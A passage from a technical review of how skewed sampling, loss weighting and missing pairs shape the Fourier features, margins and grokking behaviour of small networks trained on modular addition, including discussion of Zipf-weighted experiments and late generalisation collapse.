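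For sorted ranks, the theory therefore predicts that low frequencies grow fastest early in training. In the time frequency 1 grows a hundredfold, frequency 2 grows about 42-fold, frequency 10 about sevenfold and frequency 48 about threefold. Assigning the ranks in steps of five moves the large coefficient from frequency 1 to frequency 39, so frequency 39 should then grow fastest. Runs that share a random shuffle should tend to favour the same frequencies even if their starting weights differ, but the average over many shuffles should show no preference.

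These predictions depend on the activation. ReLU is h/2 + |h|/2, so it has the same linear half as GELU and should show a similar effect. A purely quadratic activation has c₁ = 0, which removes the exponential head start. The skew still has some influence through second-order terms, because u(x)² can also help predict which answers are common for a given a. This term pushes the output weights at frequency k in proportion to |ŝ(k)|. The push is a product of two small weights, like the pushes that build the Fourier circuit, so it has no comparable head start.

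The growth rates above also assume plain gradient descent. Adam's rescaling of gradients could compress the differences between frequencies.

### Why an early lead need not last

The first-order terms train the network to guess the answer from a alone, which under the Zipf law is right at most 19% of the time. The growth they drive depends on the gap between the true distribution of answers given a and the network's average prediction given a. Proposition 1 treats that prediction as uniform, which is reasonable only at the start of training. Once the network has learned how common each answer is for a given a, the gap closes and this growth stops.

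A theory of linear networks describes the same rise and stop. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) divides training from very small weights into two repeating steps. First, inactive neurons compete to match the part of the target that the network does not yet produce. When one of them grows large enough to affect the output noticeably, the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling, and the steps repeat on the remaining error. A two-layer linear network first fits the strongest pattern in the covariance between inputs and outputs, which removes that pattern from the remaining error. The general formula for linear networks is a conjecture, although it matched simulations in the paper well.

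For uniform a and skewed b, the covariance between a and the answer has strength |ŝ(k)|/p at frequency k, and the covariance between b and the answer is zero. The linear theory thus gives the same order of frequencies as Proposition 1. It also implies that once the network has fitted a frequency, that frequency's advantage disappears from the error.

The frequencies that grow early might still shape the later solution. The weights for b have yet to grow, and the second-order term in their gradient is largest at frequencies where û(k) and ŵ(k) are already large. A frequency that gets ahead because it helps predict the answer from a alone could therefore stay ahead when the network learns to add.

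Phase alignment makes this harder. During first-order growth, the phase of ŵ(k) settles at the phase of û(k) plus the phase of ŝ(k), and this offset is the same in every neuron. If v then grows to match, every neuron at that frequency ends up with the same phase for b. Averaging these neurons gives the correct signal at c = a + b, plus an equally strong false signal that depends on a − b. The majority vote that He and colleagues describe requires evenly spread phases to cancel such errors. The network would have to spread the phases for b again, use other neurons, or use other frequencies, and the early equations do not determine which.

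He and colleagues separated the two kinds of learning by training a ReLU network on the uniform table and swapping in a different activation at test time. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |h| or h², but fell to 4.1% with h alone, which is about chance for p = 23. The finished Fourier circuit therefore did not use the linear part of the activation. First-order growth depends entirely on that part, so a network could first learn to guess from a and later build its addition circuit through the nonlinear part.

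When training uses a random subset of the pairs, each value of a appears with an uneven set of answers, so first-order terms are present even in the standard experiment. For p = 97, random-matrix theory gives the strongest such pattern a strength of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 with 30% of the table and about 0.1 with 80%. On the same scale, the sorted Zipf law has 0.59 at frequency 1. These accidental patterns have no wave structure, yet networks trained on such sets can still finish with clean Fourier features, so moderate early first-order growth evidently does not prevent a Fourier solution. A Zipf pattern, however, is made of waves and is the same for every value of a, so the comparison leaves open whether the frequencies it favours would persist.

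Which frequencies a finished network needs also depends on margins and weight decay, which act after the period that these equations describe.

### Correlated operands

Correlation brings the first-order terms back even when both operands and the answers are uniform. Let a be uniform and b = a + d, where d is independent of a and has distribution g. The answer is then c = 2a + d. Putting this distribution into Proposition 1, again as an untested inference, gives

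dû(2k)/dt ≈ (c₁/p) conj(ĝ(k)) ŵ(k)

dv̂(2k)/dt ≈ (c₁/p) ĝ(k) ŵ(k)

dŵ(k)/dt ≈ (c₁/p) [ĝ(k) û(2k) + conj(ĝ(k)) v̂(2k)]

with 2k taken modulo p. The growth rate is √2 c₁|ĝ(k)|/p. The factor √2 appears because both operands now help to predict the answer.

When b is usually close to a, the input weights initially grow at twice the frequency of the output weights. The answer is then usually close to 2a, so a network can approximate it by doubling either operand. A wave that completes k cycles as the answer runs through the residues completes 2k cycles as a does. In the Fourier solution for addition, a neuron's input and output weights share a frequency. Besides giving some frequencies an early advantage, correlation between the operands therefore initially pushes neurons towards pairs of frequencies that addition cannot use directly.

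In the earlier example with p = 97, where d lies within 5 of zero in 90% of draws, |ĝ(k)| is 0.87 at k = 1 and 0.81 at k = 2, and it falls almost to zero by k = 9. The strongest early growth should pair frequency 1 in the output weights with frequency 2 in the input weights. If training omits 48 of the 97 differences, the effect depends on which ones. Keeping a block of 49 neighbouring differences makes |ĝ(k)| 0.63 at k = 1, while keeping 49 random ones makes it about 0.10 at a typical frequency. Omitting differences can therefore strongly favour particular frequencies while leaving every marginal uniform.

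The second-order terms mix frequencies here as well, even though every residue is equally common in both positions. The growth of û(k) now includes the products v̂(k − 2m)ŵ(m) with strength ĝ(k − m), and only the m = k term remains if g is uniform. In the example, the strength is 0.87 for neighbouring frequencies, nearly as large as the strength of 1 for the original m = k term.

When both operands are skewed but independent, the first-order terms mix frequencies too, because the weights for common operand values grow faster than those for rare ones. Neither set of input weights follows pure sinusoids from the start, and no single growth rate describes the competition between frequencies. The network can also reduce its loss by favouring common answers regardless of the input.

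### Unequal frequencies in the input encoding

The studies of sampling so far use one-hot input vectors. Kunin and colleagues instead keep the uniform table and change how they encode each number. They choose a list of p numbers, the template x, and represent the residue a by x shifted a places. The target is x shifted a + b places. A one-hot template has the same strength |x̂(k)| at every frequency k, but another template can be stronger at some frequencies than at others.

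For a two-layer network with quadratic activation, squared-error loss and very small starting weights, they find that the network learns the frequencies in decreasing order of |x̂(k)|. The pull of a frequency on an inactive neuron is proportional to |x̂(k)|³, so halving |x̂(k)| reduces the pull to an eighth. Two of the three factors come from the encoded operands and the third from the encoded answer. After the network learns one frequency, the remaining neurons follow an equation of the same form with that frequency removed.

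They tested this with p = 20, 18 neurons and a template of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The network learned the waves in that order, and the loss fell in steps. The supporting analysis assumes that a group of neurons switches to the same frequency at the same time, whereas the general method activates one neuron at a time.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends this theory to longer sequences and to groups other than the integers under modular addition. In these groups, the counterparts of frequencies are irreducible representations, which can differ in dimension. The theory predicts that networks learn the lower-dimensional representations first, even when a one-hot input weights them all equally. This effect is subtle for two inputs and grows with sequence length. In modular addition, every frequency has the same dimension, so the effect does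 not favor any frequency when the input is one-hot.

Sampling and encoding are closely analogous in one respect. When a is uniform and b is skewed, s enters the first-order equations as a convolution, as a template does, and gives each frequency its own strength. Stronger frequencies move first in both cases.

Templates and non-uniform sampling differ in their second-order terms. A template keeps the frequencies separate because each residue's code is a shifted copy of every other's, whereas sampling mixes them by giving some residues more weight than others. The head start from sampling also depends on the linear part of the activation, while the encoding result comes from a purely quadratic network.

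The targets also differ. In the encoding experiment, a weak frequency is also a small part of the target, so learning it late adds little error. With one-hot answers, every frequency contributes equally to the target, however b is distributed. The encoding result shows that unequal frequencies can determine the order of learning, but Kunin and colleagues' analysis of linear networks is the closer precedent for skewed sampling. In that analysis, the advantage ends once the network has fitted the predictable part of the answer.

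## Theory of the final solution: margins, weights and missing pairs

Unlike the early-training equations, a second theory describes only the final solution. It assumes that training runs to completion with almost no weight decay. In that limit, the solution depends on which pairs appear in training but not on how often they appear.

### Why the largest margin gives Fourier features

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-layer network with quadratic activation. For inputs a and b, a neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w adds (u(a) + v(b))²w(c) to the logit for c. The margin of a pair (a, b) is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest wrong logit, and the margin of the network is its smallest margin over all the training pairs. Doubling every weight multiplies every margin by eight, so margins are only comparable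 between networks whose weights have the same norm.

The proof uses the L2,3 norm to measure the size of the weights. This norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean lengths of each neuron's weights. A neuron's contribution to the logits also grows with the cube of its length, so splitting one neuron into several smaller copies changes neither the norm nor the total margin. The proof needs to be able to combine neurons in this way, which the ordinary Euclidean norm does not allow.

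Their theorem about wide networks and the full table, which came up earlier, also gives the largest possible margin at norm 1:

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

A network that reaches γ* uses every frequency, but each neuron has only one, with its phases aligned as in the Fourier solution. Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that as the penalty on the norm shrinks to zero, the margin of the network that minimises cross-entropy loss plus penalty approaches the largest margin, γ*.

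Single-frequency neurons win because of how a neuron produces its margin. Averaged over the table, the gap that one neuron opens between the correct answer and the average wrong one is

2/((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j)v̂(j)ŵ(−j), summed over j ≠ 0

Each term multiplies three strengths at the same frequency, while the neuron's squared length adds their squares. A frequency with a share s of the squared length therefore contributes at most s^1.5 of the maximum. A neuron with a single frequency can reach the maximum, but one that splits its squared length equally can reach only 2 × 0.5^1.5 = 0.71 of it with two frequencies and 0.32 with ten. Across the network, the largest margin also requires all the wrong answers to tie, which happens only when every frequency is present, as in the p = 5 example with both frequencies.

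Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem with p = 71 and 500 neurons. Under an L2,3 penalty, the quadratic network approached the predicted margin and its neurons had almost all their power at one frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty, which the theorem does not cover, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of a neuron's power.

A network can also fit the table without Fourier features. The same paper constructs a lookup network that gives each pair its own two neurons and has no preferred frequency. Its largest margin at norm 1, over all scalings of its weights, is about 0.385 divided by the number of pairs. For the full table with p = 97, this is a seventh of the Fourier margin.

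### Where the proof uses a uniform distribution

The proof uses a uniform distribution over pairs to find the largest possible margin, and does not assume that training pairs are sampled uniformly. A network's smallest margin equals its lowest average margin under any distribution q over the pairs, because q can put all its probability on the worst pair. Morwani and colleagues guess from the symmetry of the addition table that the hardest q is uniform, and find the networks with the largest average margin under it. They confirm the guess by showing that one of these networks has the same margin on every pair, so no other q could lower its average.

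The uniform q is therefore used to prove that a network is optimal. The training loss also averages equally over pairs, but the largest margin doesn't depend on the sampling probabilities. It does depend on which pairs are included, since removing pairs changes the minimum that defines the margin.

### Why positive weights drop out

Once a network is confident, its cross-entropy loss on a pair with margin m is roughly proportional to e^(−m). Giving the pair a weight q changes this to

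q e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log q))

so the weight only shifts the margin by log q. Suppose one pair has 8 million times the weight of another. The two have equal weighted losses when the rare pair's margin is smaller by log(8,000,000), or about 16 units of logit. If the common pair has a margin of 20, the rare one has about 4 and the network still gets it right. If the common pair has a margin of 1,600, the rare one has 1,584, which is only 1% less. Without weight decay, margins keep growing and any fixed shift becomes negligible. Two Zipf operands with p = 97 have a weight ratio of 9,409, which is a shift of 9.1.

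This argument depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss fell as 1/m, a weight ratio of 8 million would require an equal ratio of margins, which would not become negligible however large the margins grew. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers? (2021)* points out that the earlier demonstrations of weights losing their effect all used losses with exponential tails.

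Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove more generally that, as the penalty vanishes, the margin relative to the norm approaches the same maximum for any bounded positive weights. They treat two classes and say that the results extend to more. Their smoothness conditions formally exclude quadratic networks, but the logarithmic shift doesn't depend on those conditions, so the conclusion should also hold for Morwani and colleagues' network. Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, studied wide networks that learn from weighted medical outcomes and also characterised the end point of gradient descent through a maximum-margin problem.

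A maximum-margin problem can have many solutions. For modular addition, the theorem does not determine the phases or the exact number of neurons per frequency, so sampling could still influence which solution training reaches.

The cat-and-dog experiments of Byrd and Lipton fit this account. On average, 82% of their differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting but had different random starts. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, so the comparison is slightly uneven, but it suggests that changing the weights mattered no more than changing the random seed.

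### When weights do matter

Ordinary training can be far from this limit. With plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate, margins grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so increasing a margin by 16 takes about 8 million times as many steps. Morwani and colleagues doubled their learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, to make up for the shrinking gradient. In one of Byrd and Lipton's tests, language models trained with the heaviest weighting needed over 100 passes through the data before their predictions stabilised, although people usually fine-tune the same model for three or four.

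For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues bound the distance from the maximum-margin solution after t steps by a constant divided by log t. The constant is smaller when the weights concentrate on the examples that limit the margin. In the full addition table every pair limits the margin equally, so by analogy training should converge to the maximum-margin solution fastest under uniform sampling and more slowly under skewed sampling.

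If a network's logits depend only on a + b − c, as in the ideal Fourier solution, its loss is the same on every pair, so its average loss is the same under every sampling distribution. Skew therefore cannot make one set of frequencies better than another. The two-layer networks that He and colleagues describe are a partial exception, because their false peaks depend on a − b and correlated operands could favour some circuits over others. With weight decay, skew can also lower the total of loss and weight penalty for a different kind of solution.

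A rough calculation from the two margins above shows how the norm penalty for memorisation could become smaller. The calculation uses p = 97 and adds a penalty of λ times the cube of the L2,3 norm to the loss.

- Growing the full Fourier solution from zero lowers the total if λ is below about 0.00029, whatever the sampling distribution.
- Memorising one pair with two lookup neurons lowers the total if λ is below about 0.38 times that pair's sampling probability.

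With uniform sampling, memorising a pair lowers the total loss, including the weight penalty, only if λ is below 0.00004. This leaves a wide range of λ in which the Fourier solution lowers the total loss and memorising single pairs does not. When both operands follow a Zipf distribution, memorising the most common pair lowers the total loss up to λ = 0.014. At the λ where the Fourier solution stops lowering the total loss, memorising individual pairs still lowers it for 207 pairs, which make up 48% of all draws. Moderate weight decay could therefore favour a network that memorises common pairs and does not fit the others, which might help to explain the collapse seen in one small experiment with Zipf weighting. The calculation compares only two hand-built solutions, and a mixture of them could be better than either.

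Squared loss gives each logit a finite target, so margins do not keep growing. If the network can match every target exactly, all the errors are zero and positive weights do not change the result. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows this in a simplified model whose hidden dimension is at least the number of classes. The weights affect when the model learns each feature, but not the final solution.

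An image network trained with cross-entropy on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10, showed similar timing. The network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it had improved on all four by step 70.

A modular addition network with too few neurons for all the frequencies cannot match every target. Some error must remain, and the weights influence which examples it falls on. *Thumb on the Scale (2025)* cites evidence from deep networks that weighting affects smaller models more than larger ones.

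### Pairs that never appear

A pair constrains the maximum-margin solution if its weight is positive, however small, but not if its weight is zero. Suppose a is never 96 in training. The input weight for a = 96 then gets no gradient from the examples, and weight decay shrinks it to zero. The network may learn clean waves over the other residues, but it has no information about a on the 97 pairs in the row a = 96. Removing 97 pairs at random instead would leave almost all of every row in place.

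Always setting b = a is a more extreme case. With p = 97, the training set has 97 pairs, and the answer is always 2a mod 97. Every rule of the form sa + (2 − s)b mod 97 fits these data, including addition (s = 1), doubling a (s = 2) and doubling b (s = 0). There are 97 such rules, and nonlinear rules fit too.

When the training set contains only pairs with a = b, maximising the margin does not favour addition. A lookup network can have one neuron per residue x, with nonzero weights only for a = x, b = x and the answer 2x. Its margin is about 14 times as large as that of any network made of single-frequency neurons. When a and b differ, it adds equal amounts to the logits for 2a and 2b and nothing to the logit for a + b. It would therefore get every training pair right and every other pair wrong, without any Fourier features.

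Now let b lie in a band around a, with b = a + d and d at most five places from zero. This gives 1,067 training pairs and leaves the other 8,342 pairs unconstrained. Among linear rules sa + tb, only addition fits, because two neighbouring values of d are enough to force s = t = 1. A narrow band would therefore be enough to teach addition to a network that could learn only linear rules, but networks can also learn tables that agree with addition inside the band and have arbitrary answers outside it.

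The band also changes the margin of Fourier neurons, because the false peaks at 2a and 2b are now close to a + b and can increase it. If the phases of u and v match, the average gap that a neuron of frequency k produces is multiplied by 1 + ĝ(k), where ĝ(k) is the Fourier coefficient of the distribution of differences. For this band, with all differences equally common, the increase is 98% at k = 1 and close to zero at k = 9. Leaving out pairs in a structured way can therefore favour low frequencies in the final solution as well as early in training.

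The width of the band affects whether Fourier features or memorisation have the larger margin, since the lookup network's margin grows as the number of training pairs falls. These figures are for p = 97 and vanishing weight decay:

| Largest difference from a | Training pairs | Comparison of margins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 485 | Lookup beats every network of single-frequency neurons |
| 5 | 1,067 | Lookup beats the full-table Fourier solution, but perhaps not one adapted to the band |
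| 7 | 1,455 | The full-table Fourier solution beats lookup |

In the earlier example with 10% of draws outside the band, every pair has a positive probability. The most common pairs are 70 times as likely as the rarest, a shift of only 4.2 units, and the maximum-margin solution is the same as for the uniform table. Without those 10% of draws, the solution is no longer guaranteed to be the same.

### How many pairs are enough

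*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li et al., 2024) derives bounds on the number of training pairs needed to learn modular addition. It divides training into two stages. In the early stage, called the kernel regime, the weights have moved so little that the network predicts as if it used a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In the later stage, the network learns features.

In the kernel regime, a network trained on fewer than Cp² of the table's p² pairs, for some constant C, has an average squared error at least half that of a network that outputs only zeros. A large squared error doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a corresponding bound holds for accuracy.

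Fewer pairs are enough once the network has left this regime. If it fits its training pairs with a nearly maximal margin, about p^(5/3) pairs are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For p = 97, that is about 2,050 pairs, or 22% of the table. This bound uses the margin relative to the largest single weight, partly because earlier work links that norm to Adam. The lookup comparison gives a threshold of similar size for the L2,3 norm. With fewer than about 1,340 pairs, or 14% of the table, lookup has a larger margin than the full-table Fourier solution.

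The proof of the kernel bound relies on uniform sampling and uses a broader version of the earlier renaming argument. Relabelling a, b and c separately leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so learning addition is as hard as learning every scrambled version of it at once. A Zipf distribution breaks this symmetry. The bound might still hold for skewed data, but it would need a different proof.

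The p^(5/3) result assumes that training pairs are independent draws from the test distribution, which Mohamadi and colleagues take to be uniform. Its margin argument does not seem to need uniformity, so training on two Zipf operands should still guarantee low error on test pairs drawn the same way. The guarantee is much weaker for a uniform test, because the rarest pair is 26.6 times as likely there as in the Zipf distribution. A model with 1% error under Zipf sampling could have an error as high as 27% over the uniform table. For pairs that training never samples, this ratio is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Xu and colleagues' bound for shifted test data likewise requires the training and test distributions to cover the same inputs.

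### The prediction for skewed data

A mild skew with full coverage should preserve the final Fourier features, even if it changes the order in which frequencies grow early in training. A skew is mild if the logarithm of the weight ratio is small compared with the margins that weight decay and training time allow. By this measure, a ratio of 70 is milder than the 9,409 of two Zipf operands, and a ratio of 8 million would preserve the features only with exceptionally long training or very weak weight decay. In networks that keep only a few frequencies, which Morwani and colleagues' theorem does not describe, early growth could still determine which ones survive.

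Structured gaps in the training pairs may not preserve the Fourier features, and longer training or weaker weight decay would not restore the missing constraints. Depending on the gap, the network could still learn addition, favour low frequencies or memorise the training pairs.

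## Small-scale experiments with unbalanced training sets

No published study seems to have tested the predictions for skewed data directly, by drawing the two operands non-uniformly and then examining the learned features. Wang and colleagues link the training distribution to Fourier waves mathematically but do not treat skewed operands. Kikuchi and colleagues do skew the inputs, but for sums with many operands. Studies that vary many other factors also tend to hold the data fixed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares depths, architectures, activations and regularisation at p = 97, always using the same random 20% of the table.

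The closest substitute for an experiment on non-uniform sampling is Jasper Gilley's blog post *Zipfian grokking* (March 2026), which changes how much each training pair counts in the loss. The post has not been peer reviewed and covers one small architecture.

### Zipf weights on the loss

Gilley trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the network's weights in a separate step, with a weight decay of 1.0. The loss included every training pair, weighted according to Zipf's law. Zipf exponents of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 gave effective sample sizes of 2,822, 44, 5.5 and 2.5 pairs, respectively.

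| Zipf exponent | Effective sample size | Heaviest pair relative to lightest | Weight on the ten heaviest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,822 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 44 | 2,822 | 34% |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 150,000 | 77% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8 million | 94% |

The network learned to add even with the steepest weighting. The training needed to reach 95% test accuracy rose from 14,000 epochs, or passes over the training data, to 61,000. That is only a 4.4-fold increase, although the effective sample size fell by a factor of about 1,100.

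The heaviest pairs cannot explain this success. At exponent 2, the ten heaviest pairs contain at most ten values of each operand, so the network had to learn the other 87 or more from pairs that together have 6% of the weight. This is good evidence that a pair's presence matters more than its weight, and it is consistent with the argument that weighting a pair shifts its margin only by the logarithm of the weight.

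If the inputs are one-hot, Adam's rescaling probably helped with residues that appear only in light pairs. It cannot even out pairs that share a residue, because their gradients for the same weights are added together before Adam rescales them. Each residue appears in about 29 training pairs in each position. If the ranks are in random order, the heaviest of those pairs typically has about four times the weight of the next at exponent 2. An imbalance of 8 million to one across the training set can therefore be fairly modest among the pairs that affect a single input weight.

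Sampling the pairs would have been a harder test than weighting their losses. With loss weighting, the network sees every pair 61,000 times in 61,000 epochs. Sampling the same total number of examples from the steepest Zipf law would show it the rarest pair about 13 times. Gilley's results therefore can't show how long a network would take to generalise if it rarely saw some pairs.

However, the solutions did not last. Test accuracy was above 95% for 97% of the time under uniform weights, but for only 21% of the time under the steepest weighting. Fourier energy, a measure of how strongly the network follows periodic patterns, built up and collapsed in a cycle.

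A drop in Fourier energy might mean that the periodic neurons had disappeared, or that the activations of other neurons had grown much larger. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a related measure, the share of the variation in a network's hidden activations that depends only on a + b. Neurons with larger activations count for more in this measure, so it can change even if the set of patterns that the neurons can combine to produce stays the same. The drop in test accuracy, however, confirms that the network stopped adding reliably.

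Gilley does not report which frequencies the networks kept. Accuracy does not identify them, because Wang and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU network with random phases can add using any chosen nonzero frequencies. It would be useful to know whether the same frequencies reappeared after each collapse. If they did, the network had probably kept traces of its old circuit, whereas new frequencies would suggest that it had relearned the task from scratch.

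An experiment with uniform sampling and nearly the same recipe shows that this information is easy to obtain. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* also used p = 97, 30% of the pairs and AdamW with a weight decay of 1.0. It trained a network with 256 hidden neurons for up to 500,000 steps and extracted each neuron's dominant frequency and phases. Applying the same analysis to Gilley's networks would show whether the weighting affected frequency selection. The predictions for sorted residues would still be untested, because the skew is over pairs.

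### Switching a trained network to a weighted loss

Gilley also trained with uniform weights first and then switched to a weighted loss. Test performance in this experiment was 94.8%, 73.2%, 44.4% and 0.3%. In the worst case, a network that had already learned to add lost almost all of that ability.

This rules out the idea that skew only makes the Fourier solution harder to find, because these networks had already learned it. The experiment also differs from ordinary forgetting, because the training answers did not change. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) moved a trained transformer from one modulus to another, and its accuracy on the old modulus fell rapidly. There, the new task gave different answers for many of the same inputs. In Gilley's experiment, the network lost the Fourier solution even though it was still correct on every training pair after the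 switch.

According to Gilley, the skewed loss turns the Fourier solution into a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction and rises in others. A network can approach along the rising directions, stay nearby for a while because the slope is small, and then move away along a falling one. This would explain how a network could find the solution and later leave it.

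A saddle point must have zero gradient, and the solution from uniform training generally doesn't have one under the new loss. At the end of uniform training, the combined gradient from all the pairs balances weight decay. Reweighting the pairs upsets that balance, even if each pair has the same loss, because the pairs' gradients act on different weights. The loss may therefore start to decrease right after the switch, although a true saddle could lie nearby.

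The repeated cycle is a bigger problem for the saddle explanation. With small enough steps, plain gradient descent on a fixed objective never raises that objective, so a network that has moved below a saddle cannot return to it. A saddle can therefore explain one collapse, or a few collapses from successively lower saddles, but not repeated returns to the same level. AdamW can return because its momentum and rescaled steps sometimes raise the objective, so the optimiser probably contributes to the cycle whether or not there is a saddle. Measuring the slope and curvature just before a collapse would help to determine whether there is one, because near a saddle the slope is almost zero and the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

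#### A shifted optimum

Another possibility is that skewed weights favour a different solution. The earlier rough comparison of Morwani and colleagues' Fourier and lookup networks also applies to Gilley's weightings. At the penalty strength where the full Fourier solution stops reducing the loss by more than the penalty it adds, memorising a single pair still gives a net reduction for about 157 pairs at exponent 1, 64 at exponent 1.5 and 28 at exponent 2, but for none under uniform weights. Those pairs hold 66%, 92% and 98% of the weight, respectively.

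A network that memorised those 28 pairs and assigned equal probabilities to all 97 answers on the rest would have a weighted loss of about 0.1, compared with 4.6 for guessing on every pair. The weighted training loss would therefore stay low even if the network lost its ability to add.

This account requires appreciable weight decay. Musat (2025) argues in *The Geometry of Grokking* that after memorisation, gradient descent shrinks the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. The proof covers the limit where the learning rate and weight decay approach zero. Positive loss weights should make no difference in that limit, but Gilley's weight decay is far from it. Under AdamW, a decay of 1.0 cancels a full-sized step once an individual weight reaches about 1, so the margins cannot grow without bound and overwhelm the effect of skewed loss weights.

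*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a closely related explanation, comparing a circuit that memorises with one that generalises. The memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra training pair, while the generalising circuit needs weights of about the same size for any number of pairs. Below a critical number of pairs, weight decay therefore favours memorisation. The paper predicts that a network that has grokked will stop generalising if training continues on fewer pairs than this, which it calls ungrokking. Switching to a weighted loss could have a similar effect if it makes the contribution of enough pairs negligible.

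Gilley's training set may not have been much larger than the minimum needed. Singh and colleagues put the threshold for their transformers at about 25% of the table, which is about 2,350 pairs for p = 97. If the same threshold applied to Gilley's network, effectively losing the lightest sixth of its 2,822 training pairs would put the training set below it. At exponent 2, those pairs carry only 0.004% of the total weight. But the networks trained with skewed weights from the start reached 95% test accuracy, so they evidently used many very light pairs for at least part of training.

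The threshold also depends on the network. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger models generalised from smaller training sets. A wider network might therefore keep the Fourier solution under a weighting that destroys it in Gilley's network, which is one reason not to draw general conclusions from a single small architecture.

Neither a shifted optimum nor ungrokking explains the cycle by itself. If memorising the heavy pairs were the better solution overall, the network should settle on it instead of cycling.

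#### Optimiser instability

Adam can produce cycles on its own. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay. After the network had fitted its training pairs, the weights of its last layer grew rapidly until the training loss spiked and the network briefly misclassified some of those pairs. The growth then levelled off, the features changed quickly, and the cycle began again. The cycles appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all rescale gradients, but not with stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum. Raising the small constant in Adam's denominator reduced the number of cycles. At the largest value tested, there were no cycles, and the network had not generalised even after 500,000 updates.

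Zipf weights could plausibly make such instability worse. Nanda and colleagues saw similar slingshots in their two-layer transformers and tentatively suggested that gradients of very different sizes were interacting badly with adaptive optimisers. Weighting the loss by up to 8 million to one creates this kind of difference. One possible cycle starts when the network has fitted the heavy pairs. Their gradients shrink, Adam scales up the remaining gradients, and the network can learn addition from the light pairs. Weight decay gradually erodes the margins on the heavy pairs until their gradients grow and again outweigh those of the light pairs. This mechanism is consistent with Gilley's results, but it is untested.

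The resemblance to slingshots is incomplete, because Thilak and colleagues found that test accuracy usually improved around a slingshot, whereas Gilley's networks lost accuracy. Gilley's uniform runs also stayed above 95% test accuracy 97% of the time, so any instability must depend strongly on the weighting.

The switch itself also causes a temporary disturbance. At exponent 2, the heaviest pair counts about 1,700 times as much as before, while Adam's running averages still reflect the old gradients. With Adam's default settings, a sudden run of much larger gradients can briefly produce steps more than six times the usual size. Resetting the averages and lowering the learning rate at the switch would show how much this matters. Repeating the experiment with stochastic gradient descent would be more informative. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* already uses that method, with momentum,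 for plain networks at p = 97.

### Late collapse without skewed weights

Networks can also lose a generalizing solution late in training when the training data isn't skewed. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for much longer than usual. Test accuracy averaged 97% after grokking and later fell to 68%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. In the checkpoints they analysed most closely, test accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. Both final accuracies are far above chance, which is below 1% for this task, although the abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance.

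The collapsed network kept the same three frequencies, 6, 16 and 49, but they no longer dominated its weights. They held 28% of the energy in the embedding, the layer that turns residues into vectors, before grokking, 89% in the grokked network and 12% after the collapse. An even spread over all nonzero frequencies would give them about 5%. Prakash and Martin describe the attention keys, which help determine how much attention each operand receives, as still tightly tied to these frequencies. But in their own figures, the frequencies' share of the energy in the keys also fell, from about 89% to 14%.

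Prakash and Martin found a different pattern in the output when they averaged the logits over all pairs according to how far each candidate was from the correct answer. In the collapsed network, the correct answer still had the highest average logit, and the strongest frequency in this average had nearly 50 times as much power as in the grokked network. The network still had the right rule on average, even though it got about 40% of test pairs wrong. A Fourier measure could therefore rise or fall during a collapse depending on whether it used the logits or the embedding. Gilley's cycle in Fourier energy might likewise leave much of the underlying rule intact.

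To look for a cause, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any pattern but keeps the individual values. If the shuffled matrix still has an eigenvalue far larger than random-matrix theory predicts, a few extreme weights are a likely reason. They call these outlying eigenvalues correlation traps. They found none before the collapse and an average of 4.9 per weight matrix after it. The timing makes extreme weights a plausible contributor, though they might be another result of whatever caused the collapse.

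Ordinary late collapse does not explain the difference between the weightings in Gilley's networks, unless a skewed loss makes the same failure happen much sooner. In a parallel experiment on images of handwritten digits, Prakash and Martin's network fell to about 50% test accuracy without weight decay but dropped only slightly with a decay of 0.01. Gilley used a much larger decay of 1.0. The digit network also took about a million steps to collapse, while Gilley's uniform networks rarely dropped below 95%. Counting correlation traps in Gilley's networks would be an easy way to check for this failure.

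### Rare and missing groups

A third set of experiments used unbalanced groups instead of arithmetic. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue that grokking comes from distribution shift, a difference between the training and test distributions. They built artificial datasets in which each class consists of several subclasses, each a cloud of points around its own centre. The network only has to predict the class.

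The first dataset has four classes with two subclasses each, and the eight subclass centres are equally far apart. Carvalho and colleagues under-sampled one subclass in each class by a factor f, where f = 1 leaves the data balanced and f = 0 removes the subclass. With 2,000 training examples and f = 0.2, each rare subclass has 84 examples and each common one has 416. The test set had 10,000 examples, and the results combine ten runs.

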